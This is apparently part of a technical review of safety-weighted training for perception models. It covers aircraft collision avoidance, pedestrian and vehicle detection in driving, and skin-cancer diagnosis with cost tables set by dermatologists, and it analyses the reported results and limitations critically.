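This is the last column of the table. It is highest when there is just enough time to escape, and zero when the aircraft will collide anyway. A weight that simply increased as the time to collision shrank would be greatest when detection no longer helps. The ACAS X table has a similar region just before a collision, which Katz and colleagues call a notch, where the best advice is to do nothing because neither climbing nor descending would help. The subtraction removes the harm that even the best model could not prevent, as it does in Varshney's formula for a safety margin.

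To build the dataset, the researchers drew situations at random, kept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and produced a matching image in a flight simulator. If the four situations in the table were equally common, 57% of the images would show two steps left, 29% three, 14% four, and none would show one.

### What happened in the tests

Corso and colleagues tested both methods on the pendulum first. Each test run lasted up to 500 steps, or 25 seconds, and ended early if the pole leaned more than 45 degrees. They trained each network five times.

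With 10,000 noisy training images and an ordinary loss, the pole stayed up for an average of 234 steps. Adding the risk term raised the average to 492. In a separate test with only 50 training images, the average was 152 steps when the images were chosen uniformly. When they were chosen by risk, the pole stayed up for the maximum of 500 steps in every run.

Both results are the best from five values of α. The averages over all five are 466 for the loss and 390 for the chosen images, still far above the ordinary networks. The most cautious setting did worst, with 391 and 273. Corso and colleagues suggest that if α is too high, the calculation may treat failure as unavoidable in every situation. An accurate estimate then seems to make no difference, so training doesn't push the network to produce one. A designer therefore can't assume that the most cautious value of α is the safest.

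They simulated 1,000 nearly head-on encounters between aircraft, each of which would end in a near collision if neither aircraft reacted. They trained the detector three times with each method, using 10,000 images each time, and measured each detector's precision and recall on 1,000 separate images.

| Training method | Near collisions compared with ordinary training | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
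| Ordinary | | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Risk in the loss | Slightly fewer | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Risk-chosen images | 33% fewer | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Both | 37% fewer | 0.79 | 0.39 |

Near collisions fell by more than a third, although recall, the share of aircraft detected, hardly changed. The new detector found about as many aircraft overall, but more of them at the moments when finding them helped. An engineer who compared the detectors by recall alone would have seen almost no reason to prefer one. The precision figures also show that the improvement did not come from reporting aircraft more often and raising more false alarms.

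### Why the choice of images did most of the work

The shape of the risk term may partly explain why it achieved so little by itself. A detector of this kind usually gets its score from an internal number z through an S-shaped curve, q = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). For an aircraft that is really there, a small rise in z lowers cross-entropy at a rate of 1 − q and the straight-line risk at a rate of w × q × (1 − q). If the detector is nearly certain that nothing is there, with q = 0.01, these rates are 0.99 and 0.0099 × w. Relative to cross-entropy, the risk term is 50 times weaker there than at q = 0.5, so it adds least for the aircraft that the detector is furthest from finding.

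Training on risk-chosen images avoids this problem because it uses the detector's full ordinary loss. The images also contain new information, since a uniform sample includes few pictures of intruders at the critical distance and changing the loss can't add more.

Drawing images in proportion to w (resampling) and drawing them uniformly but multiplying each loss by w (reweighting) push the model in the same direction on average. But training uses small batches of images, and individual updates can differ widely from that average. Suppose 1% of images show a critical situation, and the designer wants them to supply half of the total weight. Reweighting multiplies the loss on each one by 50. With 16 images per batch, as in the aircraft experiment, 85% of batches contain no critical image, and the rest change the model suddenly and sharply. With resampling, an average batch contains eight critical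 images.

An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, analysed the difference mathematically. In their example, one group should count for 60% of the loss but makes up only 10% of the data. If g is the slope of the loss for that group, its contribution to the average squared slope is

0.6 × g² with resampling, and (0.6² / 0.1) × g² = 3.6 × g² with reweighting

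The sixfold difference limits how large each training step can safely be. Near the best solution, the stability conditions allow step sizes of up to 2 with resampling, but only up to 0.33 with reweighting. At a step size of 0.5, training with reweighting started close to the best solution but ended at a worse one.

Reweighting can also fail by having too little effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weighting affects a deep network early in training, but the effect fades if the network can classify all its training examples correctly. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same pattern. Some common techniques for preventing overfitting restore part of the effect, but designers have no clear way to decide how strongly to apply them.

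Sometimes it is better to train a model without weighting errors by their harm, and to adjust its predictions afterwards. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, counting each case of pneumonia 99 times as heavily as other cases. They also trained a model without the weights and adjusted its predictions afterwards. This second model did better even by the weighted measure, at every stage of training and in every run. They argue that heavy weights push every prediction towards pneumonia, so learning to tell sick patients from healthy ones reduces the training loss by less.

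That supports Elkan's advice to train in the ordinary way and apply the costs when making each decision. This advice is harder to follow for aircraft. The 99-to-1 ratio is the same for every patient, but the cost of missing an intruder depends on how much time is left, which the system doesn't know until it has found the intruder. Designers could lower the detection threshold for every image, but Corso and colleagues point out that this would probably cause more false alarms.

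Part of the 33% may also have arisen because the risk-chosen images probably looked more like the test encounters than the ordinary training images did. Corso and colleagues used the same ranges of speed and heading for the risk-chosen images as for the test encounters, while intruders in the ordinary images appeared anywhere in the camera's view and pointed in any direction. A third set of images, with the test's speeds and headings but no risk weights, would have shown how much this mattered.

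### What the risk function leaves out

The risk calculation assumes that each second's chance of detection depends only on the current situation, but real misses tend to come in runs, as with the pedestrian hidden in ten images in a row. If glare hides the intruder for the whole encounter, a miss with four steps left in the simplified example is certain to end in a collision, so its true risk is 100 rather than the calculated 25. A high α offers some protection, since the calculation also gives 100 when α = 0.75. Corso and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that their method doesn't yet cover systems that track an intruder by combining several pictures over time.

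The risk function also leaves out false alarms, on the grounds that they make flights less efficient but don't cause collisions. This seems to understate their harm. Katz and colleagues warn that needless alerts distract pilots and weaken their trust in the system, and a pilot who has stopped trusting it may ignore a real warning. A detector trained on the risk term alone would report an aircraft in every picture, like the car that brakes at every frame. The ordinary loss prevents this, but it doesn't weigh misses and false alarms by the harm they cause. The simulation couldn't reveal needless manoeuvres either, because every encounter in it required the aircraft to manoeuvre.

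All the encounters followed straight lines, with speeds and headings drawn uniformly from fixed ranges. The developers of ACAS X tested it on more realistic encounters, generated from statistics on nine months of American radar tracks. Corso and colleagues also used a non-standard definition of a near collision. They counted aircraft that came within 50 metres vertically and 100 metres horizontally, while the usual limits are 100 feet (30 metres) and 500 feet (152 metres). Fewer than one near collision in ten is an actual collision, so estimating deaths would take a further step.

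Corso and colleagues say that their method offers no guarantee, and that a detector trained this way needs further testing before it is used in flight. As with test-driving cars, this testing is difficult because dangerous events are rare, but engineers can reduce the number of simulations needed by simulating dangerous encounters more often than they occur in real flight and correcting for this afterwards.

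### Later work on testing, training and correction in flight

The same research group next published *AVOIDDS* (Smyers, Katz and colleagues, 2023), which provides 72,000 simulated images with varied weather, places and aircraft for testing detectors, along with a simulator that counts near collisions. The group tested its detectors in 8,640 simulated encounters, in which the aircraft still flew in straight lines. Detectors with better image scores generally had fewer near collisions, but there were exceptions. The Boeing 737 was the easiest of three aircraft to detect, yet its rate of near collisions was between those of the two smaller aircraft.

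In *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023) started from a limit on the probability of failure and searched for every level of detector performance that would meet it. This suits certification better than minimising risk because it gives developers a target, but it requires many simulations. On the pendulum, trying every combination on a grid took 4.41 million runs, while more selective methods found most of the safe combinations in 5,000.

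Several robotics researchers have since put collision risk into training. In *MonoMPC*, Sharma, Jadhav and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict how much room a robot with one camera will have along a planned path. They added a term to the ordinary loss that measures whether the prediction correctly separates safe paths from collisions. The term uses plain cross-entropy, which gives a missed collision no more weight than a false alarm. Their robot succeeded seven times as often as one using a standard navigation program, but that figure compares whole systems, so it doesn't measure the effect of the added term. *Model-Based Imitation Learning For Monocular Vision-Based Navigation* (2026) uses a similar sum of losses, with an adjustable weight on each. In *Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter* (2026), a drone's vision network learns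 to predict future collision risk from simulated flights. The researchers chose a risk formula with no sudden change of slope at the edge of the safety margin, to avoid the kind of training problems that yes-or-no decisions cause.

Other researchers leave the detector unchanged and correct for its errors during use. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) does this for cruise control in cars. The system estimates which true situations could have produced the detector's output, then acts as if the riskiest one were real. In simulation, it prevented 33 of 45 safety failures and made journeys only 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to unreliable estimates of the possible situations. This approach needs no retraining, but like Corso and colleagues' error model, it depends on knowing how wrong the detector can be.

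*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses an idea close to the weight w while a car is driving. Its system places an imaginary object at many points on the road and checks whether the object would change what the car does. It then examines in high resolution only the areas where an object would matter to the car's action. On three sets of driving images, it chose the same action as a full high-resolution search about 98% of the time, while processing about a quarter of the pixels. The system looks for changes in the car's action, not for harm, so it treats a needless slowdown and a prevented collision alike.

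## Road perception: weighting pedestrians and vehicles by danger

Corso and colleagues could calculate the harm of each missed aircraft because two aircraft in open sky are fairly easy to simulate. A city street is harder to simulate because it may contain dozens of people and vehicles that react to one another. Researchers who train detectors for cars have therefore often used a stand-in for harm that they can compute from a single scene, such as how near an object is or how soon the car could hit it.

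Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues changed the training loss for pedestrians whom the car could soon hit (*A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, 2024). Liao, Cheng and colleagues gave more weight to the side of each object nearest the car (*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, 2026). Neither group used injury data.

### Time to collision

The time to collision is how long two road users would take to collide if both kept their current speed and direction. A car moving at 10 metres per second towards a stationary object 20 metres ahead has a time to collision of 2 seconds. In this simple version, the time to collision is undefined for a pedestrian standing on the kerb, even though they might step out.

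Lyssenko and colleagues instead use reachable sets. A road user's reachable set at time t contains every position that they could have got to by then, however unlikely. The time to collision is the first moment when the two sets overlap:

TTC = the smallest t at which R_car(t) and R_pedestrian(t) overlap

Suppose a pedestrian is standing 20 metres ahead of the car and 2 metres to the side of its path, and can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared in any direction. The pedestrian's reachable set is a circle with a radius of 1 metre after one second and 4 metres after two. If the car continues at 10 metres per second, it first touches the circle after about 1.8 seconds.

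This is cautious, but it leaves out probability and severity. Someone waiting for a bus gets the same time to collision as a child in the same place who is about to chase a ball, and a slow car can have the same time to collision as a fast one.

Slow cars cause another problem. A car that is barely moving has a tiny reachable set, so a pedestrian right in front of it may have a long time to collision, even though the car could speed up at any moment. Lyssenko and colleagues therefore combine time and distance into a criticality score, κ, between 0 and 1:

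κ_time = 1 − (TTC / TTC_max)²

κ_distance = 1 − (d / d_max)²

κ = (2 × κ_time + κ_distance) / 3

The time part of the score is 0 when the time to collision exceeds TTC_max, and the distance part is 0 when the distance exceeds d_max. Suppose the limits are 5 seconds and 40 metres. A pedestrian 20 metres away with a time to collision of 2 seconds has a κ of 0.81. A pedestrian 4 metres in front of a nearly stationary car, with a time to collision over 5 seconds, has a κ of 0.33. The researchers chose to weight time twice as heavily as distance, arguing that time reflects how both parties are moving.

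### What the altered loss changes

Lyssenko and colleagues tested two detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS. Both normally train with the focal loss, a version of cross-entropy that shrinks the loss on cases the model already gets right. Most of an image is easy background, which would otherwise dominate training. If the model gives a real pedestrian a probability of p, the focal loss is, apart from a constant factor,

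−(1 − p)² × ln p

The altered version subtracts the criticality score from the exponent:

−(1 − p)^(2 − κ) × ln p

The loss is unchanged when κ is 0. When κ is 1, the exponent falls from 2 to 1, which multiplies the loss by 1 / (1 − p). This factor is 10 when the model assigns the pedestrian a probability of 0.9, but only about 1.1 when it assigns 0.1.

If missing a critical pedestrian is ten times as bad as missing a distant one, the loss should be ten times as large whatever the value of p, as it would be with a fixed weight. The altered loss instead has its largest multiplier for critical pedestrians the model already detects with confidence, and is almost unchanged for those it is about to miss.

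The contrast is even greater for the slope of the loss, which drives training. The last column of the table shows how hard the altered loss pushes p upwards, relative to the ordinary focal loss. This column assumes the same S-shaped output curve as in the aircraft detector.

| Probability given to a real pedestrian | Ordinary focal loss | Altered loss at κ = 1 | Loss multiplied by | Push multiplied by |
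|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.87 | 2.07 | 1.1 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.173 | 0.347 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.0011 | 0.0105 | 10 | 6.7 |

For a pedestrian the model scores at 0.1, the altered loss raises the score slightly less strongly than the ordinary loss does. Its effect is stronger only for scores above about 0.24. Any benefit therefore probably comes from borderline pedestrians, whom a small increase in score can turn from misses into detections, rather than from those the model scores near zero.

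The altered loss has two practical advantages. Nobody has to choose a weight, and the loss never exceeds ordinary cross-entropy, so it can't cause the sudden jumps in training that a fixed weight of 50 can.

### Four or five more pedestrians

The researchers trained and tested the detectors on nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. They called a pedestrian critical if the time to collision was under 1.7 seconds and the distance under 20 metres. A car at 30 miles per hour needs about 1.7 seconds to brake to a stop. Only 159 of roughly 7,700 pedestrians in the test images were critical.

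The table includes a comparison in which the researchers lowered the exponent from 2 to 1 for everything, dangerous or not. The counts follow from the recall figures.

| Detector | Loss | Recall for critical pedestrians | Number found, out of 159 | Precision for all pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | Ordinary focal loss | 0.881 | 140 | 0.782 |
| RetinaNet | Exponent of 1 for everything | 0.899 | 143 | 0.830 |
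| RetinaNet | Altered by criticality | 0.906 | 144 | 0.778 |
| FCOS | Ordinary focal loss | 0.918 | 146 | 0.316 |
| FCOS | Exponent of 1 for everything | 0.830 | 132 | 0.320 |
| FCOS | Altered by criticality | 0.950 | 151 | 0.322 |

With the criticality score, RetinaNet found four more critical pedestrians and FCOS found five more. Changing the exponent alone, which has nothing to do with danger, accounted for three of RetinaNet's four. That version also had the highest precision, but it found fewer of the other pedestrians.

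With the same plain change, FCOS detected 14 fewer critical pedestrians. A gain of five is hard to attribute to the criticality score if one setting can move the count by 14. Lyssenko and colleagues report one result for each version and give no measure of how much the count varies between training runs.

The numbers are also too small to rule out chance. Suppose the altered FCOS found five pedestrians that the ordinary one missed, and missed none that the ordinary one found. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that one-sided would still happen one time in sixteen. The 159 may also count some people more than once, because nuScenes has about two labelled frames per second and the same person can appear in several. Researchers testing two detectors on separate groups of pedestrians would need about 940 critical ones in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference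 as large as the one for FCOS.

Some evidence supports the method. Both detectors improved, and their accuracy on pedestrians in general hardly changed. FCOS also found more critical pedestrians at each of four levels of visibility, so the gain wasn't limited to people in plain view, but it found only five more in total, or about one per level.

Recordings of ordinary driving rarely contain many dangerous moments. In *Risk Ranked Recall*, Bansal, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed measuring recall separately for three ranks of object. An object poses an imminent risk if it will collide with the car before the car can stop, assuming neither changes speed or direction. It poses a potential risk if they could collide under the hardest possible acceleration or braking. Everything else goes in the third rank. In 24 sequences from a public Waymo dataset, 952 of 27,973 labelled objects posed a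 potential risk and none posed an imminent one. Bansal and colleagues conclude that developers need artificial scenes to test the cases that matter most.

### Covering the near side of an object

A detector can also find an object but misjudge where it is. Many detectors used in cars draw a three-dimensional box around each object. These boxes are usually scored by intersection over union (IoU), which is the space shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total space they cover. IoU is the same whether the predicted box is a metre too near or a metre too far. But if the detector places a lorry a metre too far away, the car has a metre less room than its planning software allows for.

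Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *EC-IoU*, gave each point of the true box a weight that depends on its distance from the car:

weight = (distance to the object's centre / distance to the point)^α

Their score, the ego-centric IoU, is then

EC-IoU = weighted area of the overlap / (weighted area of the true box + area of the predicted box outside it)

If a car 4 metres long and 2 metres wide is centred 10 metres ahead, a predicted box 1 metre too near or too far has an IoU of 6 / 10 = 0.6. With α = 2, the nearer box has an EC-IoU of about 0.66 and the farther one about 0.54. With α = 4, the scores are about 0.72 and 0.47. The researchers train a detector with 1 − EC-IoU as a loss.

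The weight is always 1 at the object's centre, so EC-IoU ranks different boxes for the same object but doesn't treat a near object as more important than a distant one. Lyssenko and colleagues' score ranks pedestrians by danger but doesn't affect where the detector places them. Liao and colleagues suggest combining their EC-IoU loss with a weight for each object.

### How well the safety score predicts collisions

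In *USC*, the same group (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) also designed a score for comparing finished detectors, which multiplies two fractions. The first is the share of the true object that the predicted box covers in the camera's view. The second is a ratio of distances that falls below 1 if the predicted box is too far away. If the near side of a lorry is at 8 metres and the detector places it at 9, this ratio is about 8/9.

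Neither fraction falls if the box is too near or too big, so a box that started at the car's bumper and filled the whole view would score a perfect 1. The researchers therefore average the result with the standard nuScenes detection score, which accounts for accuracy, missed objects and false alarms.

To check the combined score, they simulated a car parking itself while a pedestrian crossed its path. The car braked fully whenever its detector reported something within braking range. They ran 100 simulations for each of twelve detectors and compared the collision rates with the detectors' scores. Ignoring the sign, the combined score had a correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate. The correlation was 0.699 for mean average precision, a common measure of how well a detector finds objects without reporting false ones. The standard nuScenes score, which developers already used, had a correlation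 of 0.806, nearly halfway from mean average precision to the combined score.

These figures are imprecise because they come from only twelve detectors. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.75 to 0.98 for the combined score and from 0.21 to 0.91 for mean average precision. Ten of the twelve were retrained versions of a single detector, and the only task was parking, so the ranking might not hold for different designs or faster roads. The test also counted only collisions, so a detector that reported obstacles everywhere would have scored perfectly.

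Liao and colleagues' safety measures can still detect errors that ordinary scores miss. In their 2026 paper, they compared detectors using only the car's own laser scanner with detectors that also used one at the roadside. Adding the roadside scanner raised ordinary accuracy, measured from the car's viewpoint, from 57.0 to 67.5. When the researchers matched boxes by EC-IoU instead, the scores were 55.1 without the roadside scanner and 55.8 with it, so almost all of the advantage disappeared. The roadside data helped the detector find objects, but the detector tended to place them slightly too far from the car.

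The same paper also estimates how many collisions the roadside equipment would prevent, but the score is only a stand-in for collisions and can't support that estimate. Liao and colleagues assume a junction with 5.48 collisions a year, a correlation of −0.8 between score and collisions, and a straight-line relationship. They predict that a camera and laser scanner together would reduce collisions to 2.67 a year. By the same formula, roadside equipment would prevent every collision at a junction with 1.44 a year, and more collisions than occur at any safer junction. They acknowledge that the assumptions are strong and call for closed-loop simulations and long-term field studies.

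### Gains from retraining detectors

The 2024 experiment with EC-IoU used KITTI, another driving dataset. Further training with an ordinary IoU loss raised the detector's average safety score from 7.23 to 9.36, and training with EC-IoU raised it to 10.07. Three quarters of the gain therefore came from the extra training and the IoU loss, without any weighting for safety. These were the best results from ten runs, so they are probably higher than the average.

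The method worked least well for pedestrians, whom a collision would hurt most. Their safety score fell from 5.59 to 5.26. Liao and colleagues suggest this is because pedestrians are small and the dataset has far fewer of them than cars (4,487 compared with 28,742). Few of the pedestrians were close to the camera, where the weights have the most effect.

The 2026 experiment was better controlled. The researchers gave two detectors, PGD and PETR, the same amount of further training with either their original loss or the EC-IoU loss, and averaged three runs of each. With α = 4, the combined safety score rose slightly for both detectors, from 64.19 to 65.36 for PGD and from 64.10 to 64.79 for PETR. Ordinary accuracy also rose slightly.

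### The fall in SparseDrive's collision rate

SparseDrive is a model that turns camera images into a planned path. Liao and colleagues added the EC-IoU loss to its detection training and changed nothing else. Over ten training runs, the average collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.086% with α = 2 and to 0.078% with α = 4, the latter a drop of nearly 30%. The ordinary detection score fell by about one point.

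However, the car's actions did not affect the scene. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) explains that researchers compute this kind of rate by placing a car-sized box at each point along the planned path and checking whether it overlaps any vehicle or pedestrian in the recording. Nobody in the recording reacts to the plan, and the model never faces the consequences of its earlier mistakes. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024), who designed the model, acknowledge in *SparseDrive* that such open-loop tests can't fully represent its performance.

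The drop is also based on few cases. The nuScenes test set has 5,119 usable samples, and the rate is an average over several moments along each path. On average, the plan overlapped something in about 5.7 samples per moment before the change and 4.0 after. Averaging ten runs makes luck in training an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't add dangerous situations to the test set.

In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car according to its plan and then generates what the cameras would see from the new position. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) tested the original SparseDrive on NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test of staged dangerous encounters. It collided in 28.0% of them, though its collision rate on the nuScenes recordings was only 0.094%. They then retrained only the planning part, using 50 artificial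 dangerous scenes mixed with ordinary driving. Collisions in the closed-loop test fell to 12.2%, but the open-loop rate on the recordings hardly changed, at 0.088%, so engineers looking only at that rate would have seen almost no improvement.

Closed-loop collision rates seem to depend heavily on how researchers set up the test. *CriticalScenes* (2026) reports a rate of 52.7% for the original SparseDrive on NeuroNCAP, nearly twice Seyam and colleagues' figure. The paper also found that retraining another driving model, UniAD, cut its collision rate from 9.64% to 3.63% in open-loop tests on dangerous scenes, but only from 66.7% to 65.2% in closed-loop tests.

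*DriveE2E* (2025) compared versions of UniAD saved at different stages of training and found that the open-loop collision rate broadly followed success in closed-loop driving, though it fluctuated much more. The drop of nearly 30% is therefore some evidence that the EC-IoU loss makes SparseDrive safer, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how much crashes on the road would fall.

Seyam and colleagues also found that SparseDrive had detected the threat in 95.8% of its closed-loop collisions, but they counted a threat as detected if the model picked up the other vehicle at least half the time. Better detection might still prevent more than a few of these collisions, because a model can meet that standard while placing the vehicle too far away, which is the error that EC-IoU is meant to correct. Measuring how much this error matters would require running the EC-IoU version of SparseDrive through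 a closed-loop test.

### When nearness is a good proxy for harm

Distance is a good guide to which objects could matter in the next few seconds. At city speeds, missing a pedestrian 60 metres away is rarely urgent, because the detector will get many more chances to detect them. Distance alone may be enough. When Lyssenko and colleagues dropped time to collision from the score, both detectors found as many critical pedestrians as before, but they also raised more false alarms.

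It works less well in the last second before a collision. A car braking to a stop covers half the distance it would cover in the same time at a constant speed, so a car that needs 1.7 seconds to stop can avoid a stationary pedestrian if it brakes at least 0.85 seconds before it would have hit them. The table shows what happens at 30 miles per hour (48 km/h), ignoring any delay before the brakes work. The last column uses the earlier limit of 5 seconds.

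| Time to collision when braking starts | Speed at impact | κ_time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 seconds | No impact | 0.88 |
| 0.85 seconds | Just stops in time | 0.97 |
| 0.5 seconds | 31 km/h | 0.99 |
| 0.1 seconds | 45 km/h | 1.00 |

The score is highest at 0.1 seconds, when detecting the pedestrian reduces the impact speed by only 3 km/h. Corso and colleagues avoided this problem with aircraft by weighting each situation by how much a detection can still change the outcome. For a car, that weight would be highest around the last moment when braking can prevent the collision, then fall gradually, because later braking still reduces the impact speed. The mistake probably had little effect here, since κ_time hardly varies over the last second. It would matter more with a score that rose steeply as the collision approached.

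Distance is also a misleading measure of danger when speeds or road layouts vary. At 30 metres per second on a motorway, a stationary car 60 metres ahead is 2 seconds away. A car 2 metres away in the next lane may be harmless because it is moving at the same speed. A pedestrian behind a crash barrier is close but fairly safe. Liao and colleagues list time to collision, road geometry and people's intentions as factors to add in future work.

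Even a perfect ranking of dangers would not measure harm, because it has no units. A κ of 0.8 doesn't mean twice as many injuries as a κ of 0.4, so engineers can't use the ranking to check whether a car meets a limit on deaths per hour, or to decide how many unnecessary stops are worth one prevented collision.

### The missing cost of false alarms

Lyssenko and colleagues set κ to 0 for the background, so training penalises a false alarm equally wherever it occurs. A falsely detected pedestrian directly in front of a fast car could cause an emergency stop and a rear-end crash, while one far off on the pavement would probably change nothing. The researchers recognise that false alarms are a safety concern but leave their criticality to future work. Their detectors work on flat images, so a false pedestrian has no recorded position from which to calculate a time to collision. A detector that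 draws three-dimensional boxes gives each false alarm a position, so engineers could score false alarms by danger too.

Bansal and colleagues accept that a detector with good risk-ranked recall but low precision might make a car impossible to drive, but argue that "it is still safe". This leaves out crashes from behind, which false detections could cause by making the car brake needlessly.

The test of distance alone shows the drawback of leaving out false alarms. RetinaNet's precision fell from 0.778 with the full score to 0.721 with distance alone, or from 29 false alarms per 100 correct detections to 39, while its recall for critical pedestrians stayed the same. FCOS had far more false alarms with either loss, about two for every pedestrian it found. A car could not brake for all of them, so its engineers would have to raise the confidence needed to report a pedestrian. The detector might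 then miss some or all of the five extra critical pedestrians it had found with the altered loss.

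## Skin-cancer diagnosis: training on a table of costs set by doctors

The researchers who used distance to approximate danger on the road chose their own formulas, but designers of medical models can ask doctors, who weigh one harm against another every day, how harmful each error would be. In *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023) trained a model using a table in which dermatologists had scored each possible diagnosis for each condition the patient might actually have.

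Missing a melanoma can kill the patient, while missing a basal cell carcinoma, a more common cancer that rarely spreads, is usually less serious. Mistaking a harmless mole for a melanoma can lead to needless surgery, anxiety and expense. A single ratio that weighs misses against false alarms can't represent all these differences.

### The reward table

Three dermatologists on the research team agreed on the table before training. It covers seven conditions: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, a precancerous condition called actinic keratosis, and four harmless ones, including ordinary moles. Each row is a true condition, each column is a diagnosis, and each of the 49 entries is a reward or a penalty, so the table is a harm function with the sign reversed. The entries don't depend on the patient, so missing a melanoma has the same penalty at age 30 as at 90.

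The rewards below are invented to show the arithmetic for three of the conditions.

| Truth | Diagnosis: melanoma | Diagnosis: basal cell carcinoma | Diagnosis: mole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | +5 | −3 | −10 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | −1 | +3 | −5 |
| Mole | −2 | −2 | +1 |

Suppose a patient's lesion has a 20% chance of being a melanoma, a 5% chance of being a basal cell carcinoma and a 75% chance of being a mole. The expected rewards of two of the diagnoses are

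melanoma: 0.20 × 5 + 0.05 × (−1) + 0.75 × (−2) = −0.55

mole: 0.20 × (−10) + 0.05 × (−5) + 0.75 × 1 = −1.50

The third diagnosis, basal cell carcinoma, comes to −1.95. "Melanoma" is therefore the best answer, although the lesion is nearly four times as likely to be a mole. The general rule, which *Decision-Focused Sequential Experimental Design* (2026) gives in terms of costs, is to choose the diagnosis j with the lowest value of

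Σ over i of P(Y = i | x) × C_ij

where C_ij is the cost of diagnosing j when the truth is i.

### How the model learned from the table

Barata and colleagues first trained an ordinary image network on HAM10000, a public set of 10,015 magnified skin images. *Evaluation of Big Data based CNN Models in Classification of Skin Lesions* (2020) lists 6,705 moles, 1,113 melanomas and 514 basal cell carcinomas in this set. To compensate for the imbalance, the team used a cross-entropy loss that gave rarer conditions more weight.

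They then trained a second, smaller network by reinforcement learning. It took the first network's seven probabilities and internal description of the image, and predicted a reward for each diagnosis. During training, the program usually chose the diagnosis with the highest predicted reward, but sometimes chose at random to try the others too. It then looked up the actual reward in the table and adjusted the network to bring the prediction closer to it.

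This method, deep Q-learning, is best known from video games, where each move affects what happens next. A diagnosis doesn't affect which image comes next, so any later rewards are the same whatever the model answers. An ideal network would therefore learn

Q(x, d) = Σ over y of P(y | x) × r(y, d) + a constant

where r(y, d) is the table's reward for diagnosis d when the truth is y. Apart from the constant, this is the calculation for the single lesion above.

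### More cancers found, more errors elsewhere

The researchers tested both models on 1,511 other images from six countries. The counts in the table follow from their percentages and error totals.

| | Ordinary training | Trained on rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas recognised, out of 171 | 105 (61.4%) | 136 (79.5%) |
| Basal cell carcinomas recognised, out of 93 | 74 (79.6%) | 81 (87.1%) |
| Errors on the other five conditions, out of 1,247 images | 213 | 286 |
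| All errors | 298 | 333 |

Doctors call the percentages in the first two rows sensitivity, which is the same as recall. The model recognised 31 more melanomas, most of which the ordinary model had called moles, and 7 more basal cell carcinomas. But it made 73 more errors on the other conditions, nearly all of which are harmless. Barata and colleagues report that average accuracy rose from 77.8% to 79.2%, but that figure seems to give each condition equal weight. The share of all images that the model diagnosed correctly fell from 80.3% to 78.0%.

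By these counts, the exchange is worthwhile if misdiagnosing a cancer is more than about twice as bad as misdiagnosing one of the other lesions, and most dermatologists would surely agree that it is. But the counts are only a rough guide, because some errors wouldn't affect the patient. A surgeon would still remove a melanoma that the model had called a basal cell carcinoma, and a patient with a mole isn't harmed if the model calls it another harmless growth.

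False alarms add up when many people use a system. *AI-based skin cancer detection*, a commentary on a skin-cancer app, reports that the app had a sensitivity of 87–95% but also flagged 22–30% of harmless lesions. The app's users had more insurance claims for harmless lesions than other people did, with an emotional and financial toll on patients and the health system.

### What dermatologists did with the advice

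Barata and colleagues then recruited 89 dermatologists for an online test. Each diagnosed an image and chose what to do about it, first alone and then with the output of one of the two models.

| | Alone | With the ordinary model | With the reward-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 68.0% | 75.3% | 79.9% |
| Melanomas recognised | 62.4% | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Best management chosen | 57.4% | 61.7% | 65.3% |
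| Best management chosen for melanomas | 70.1% | 73.4% | 86.4% |

MedUni Vienna's press release *Skin cancer diagnosis* (2023) credits reinforcement learning with a 12% rise in correct diagnoses. The rise is 12 percentage points over doctors working alone, and the ordinary model already gave 7.3 of those points, so the rewards added fewer than five. With either model, part of the gain may also have come from doctors looking at the image twice.

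The mix of images also favoured the cautious model. Every batch of ten had two melanomas and three moles, whereas in the full test set moles outnumbered melanomas by more than five to one. The reward-trained model improved management by 3.6 points over the ordinary one, and if each image counted equally, melanomas would account for about 2.6 of those points. In a clinic with fewer melanomas, the gain would probably be smaller.

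The researchers suggest that the dermatologists did better because the new model was less overconfident. They measured how widely each model spread its probabilities, using entropy, which is 0 bits for complete certainty and 1 bit for two equally likely answers. Median entropy rose from 0.30 bits to 1.46 bits with the new model. But a model can spread its probabilities more widely without being well calibrated, and training on rewards doesn't particularly encourage calibrated probabilities.

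This kind of advice can also make a doctor too cautious. If the model answers "melanoma", the doctor can't tell whether that is because the lesion is likely to be one or because missing one would be very harmful. A doctor who then adds the usual caution would count the same harm twice. Showing the probability and the recommended action separately would avoid this.

### Costs in training or at the decision

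Instead of training on a table of costs, designers can follow Elkan's advice and apply the costs to the model's probabilities after training, as in the calculation for the single lesion. If the probabilities are exactly right, this gives the same decisions as an ideal network trained on the rewards.

For two classes, Elkan also proved that changing the training data can have the same effect as changing the threshold. To turn a 50% threshold into a threshold of p, a designer keeps all the positive examples and multiplies the number of negative ones by p / (1 − p). For a threshold of 10%, that means keeping one in nine negatives. But Elkan argues that changing the data this way has little effect on some standard methods, such as decision trees, where it hardly changes which questions the tree uses to divide the data.

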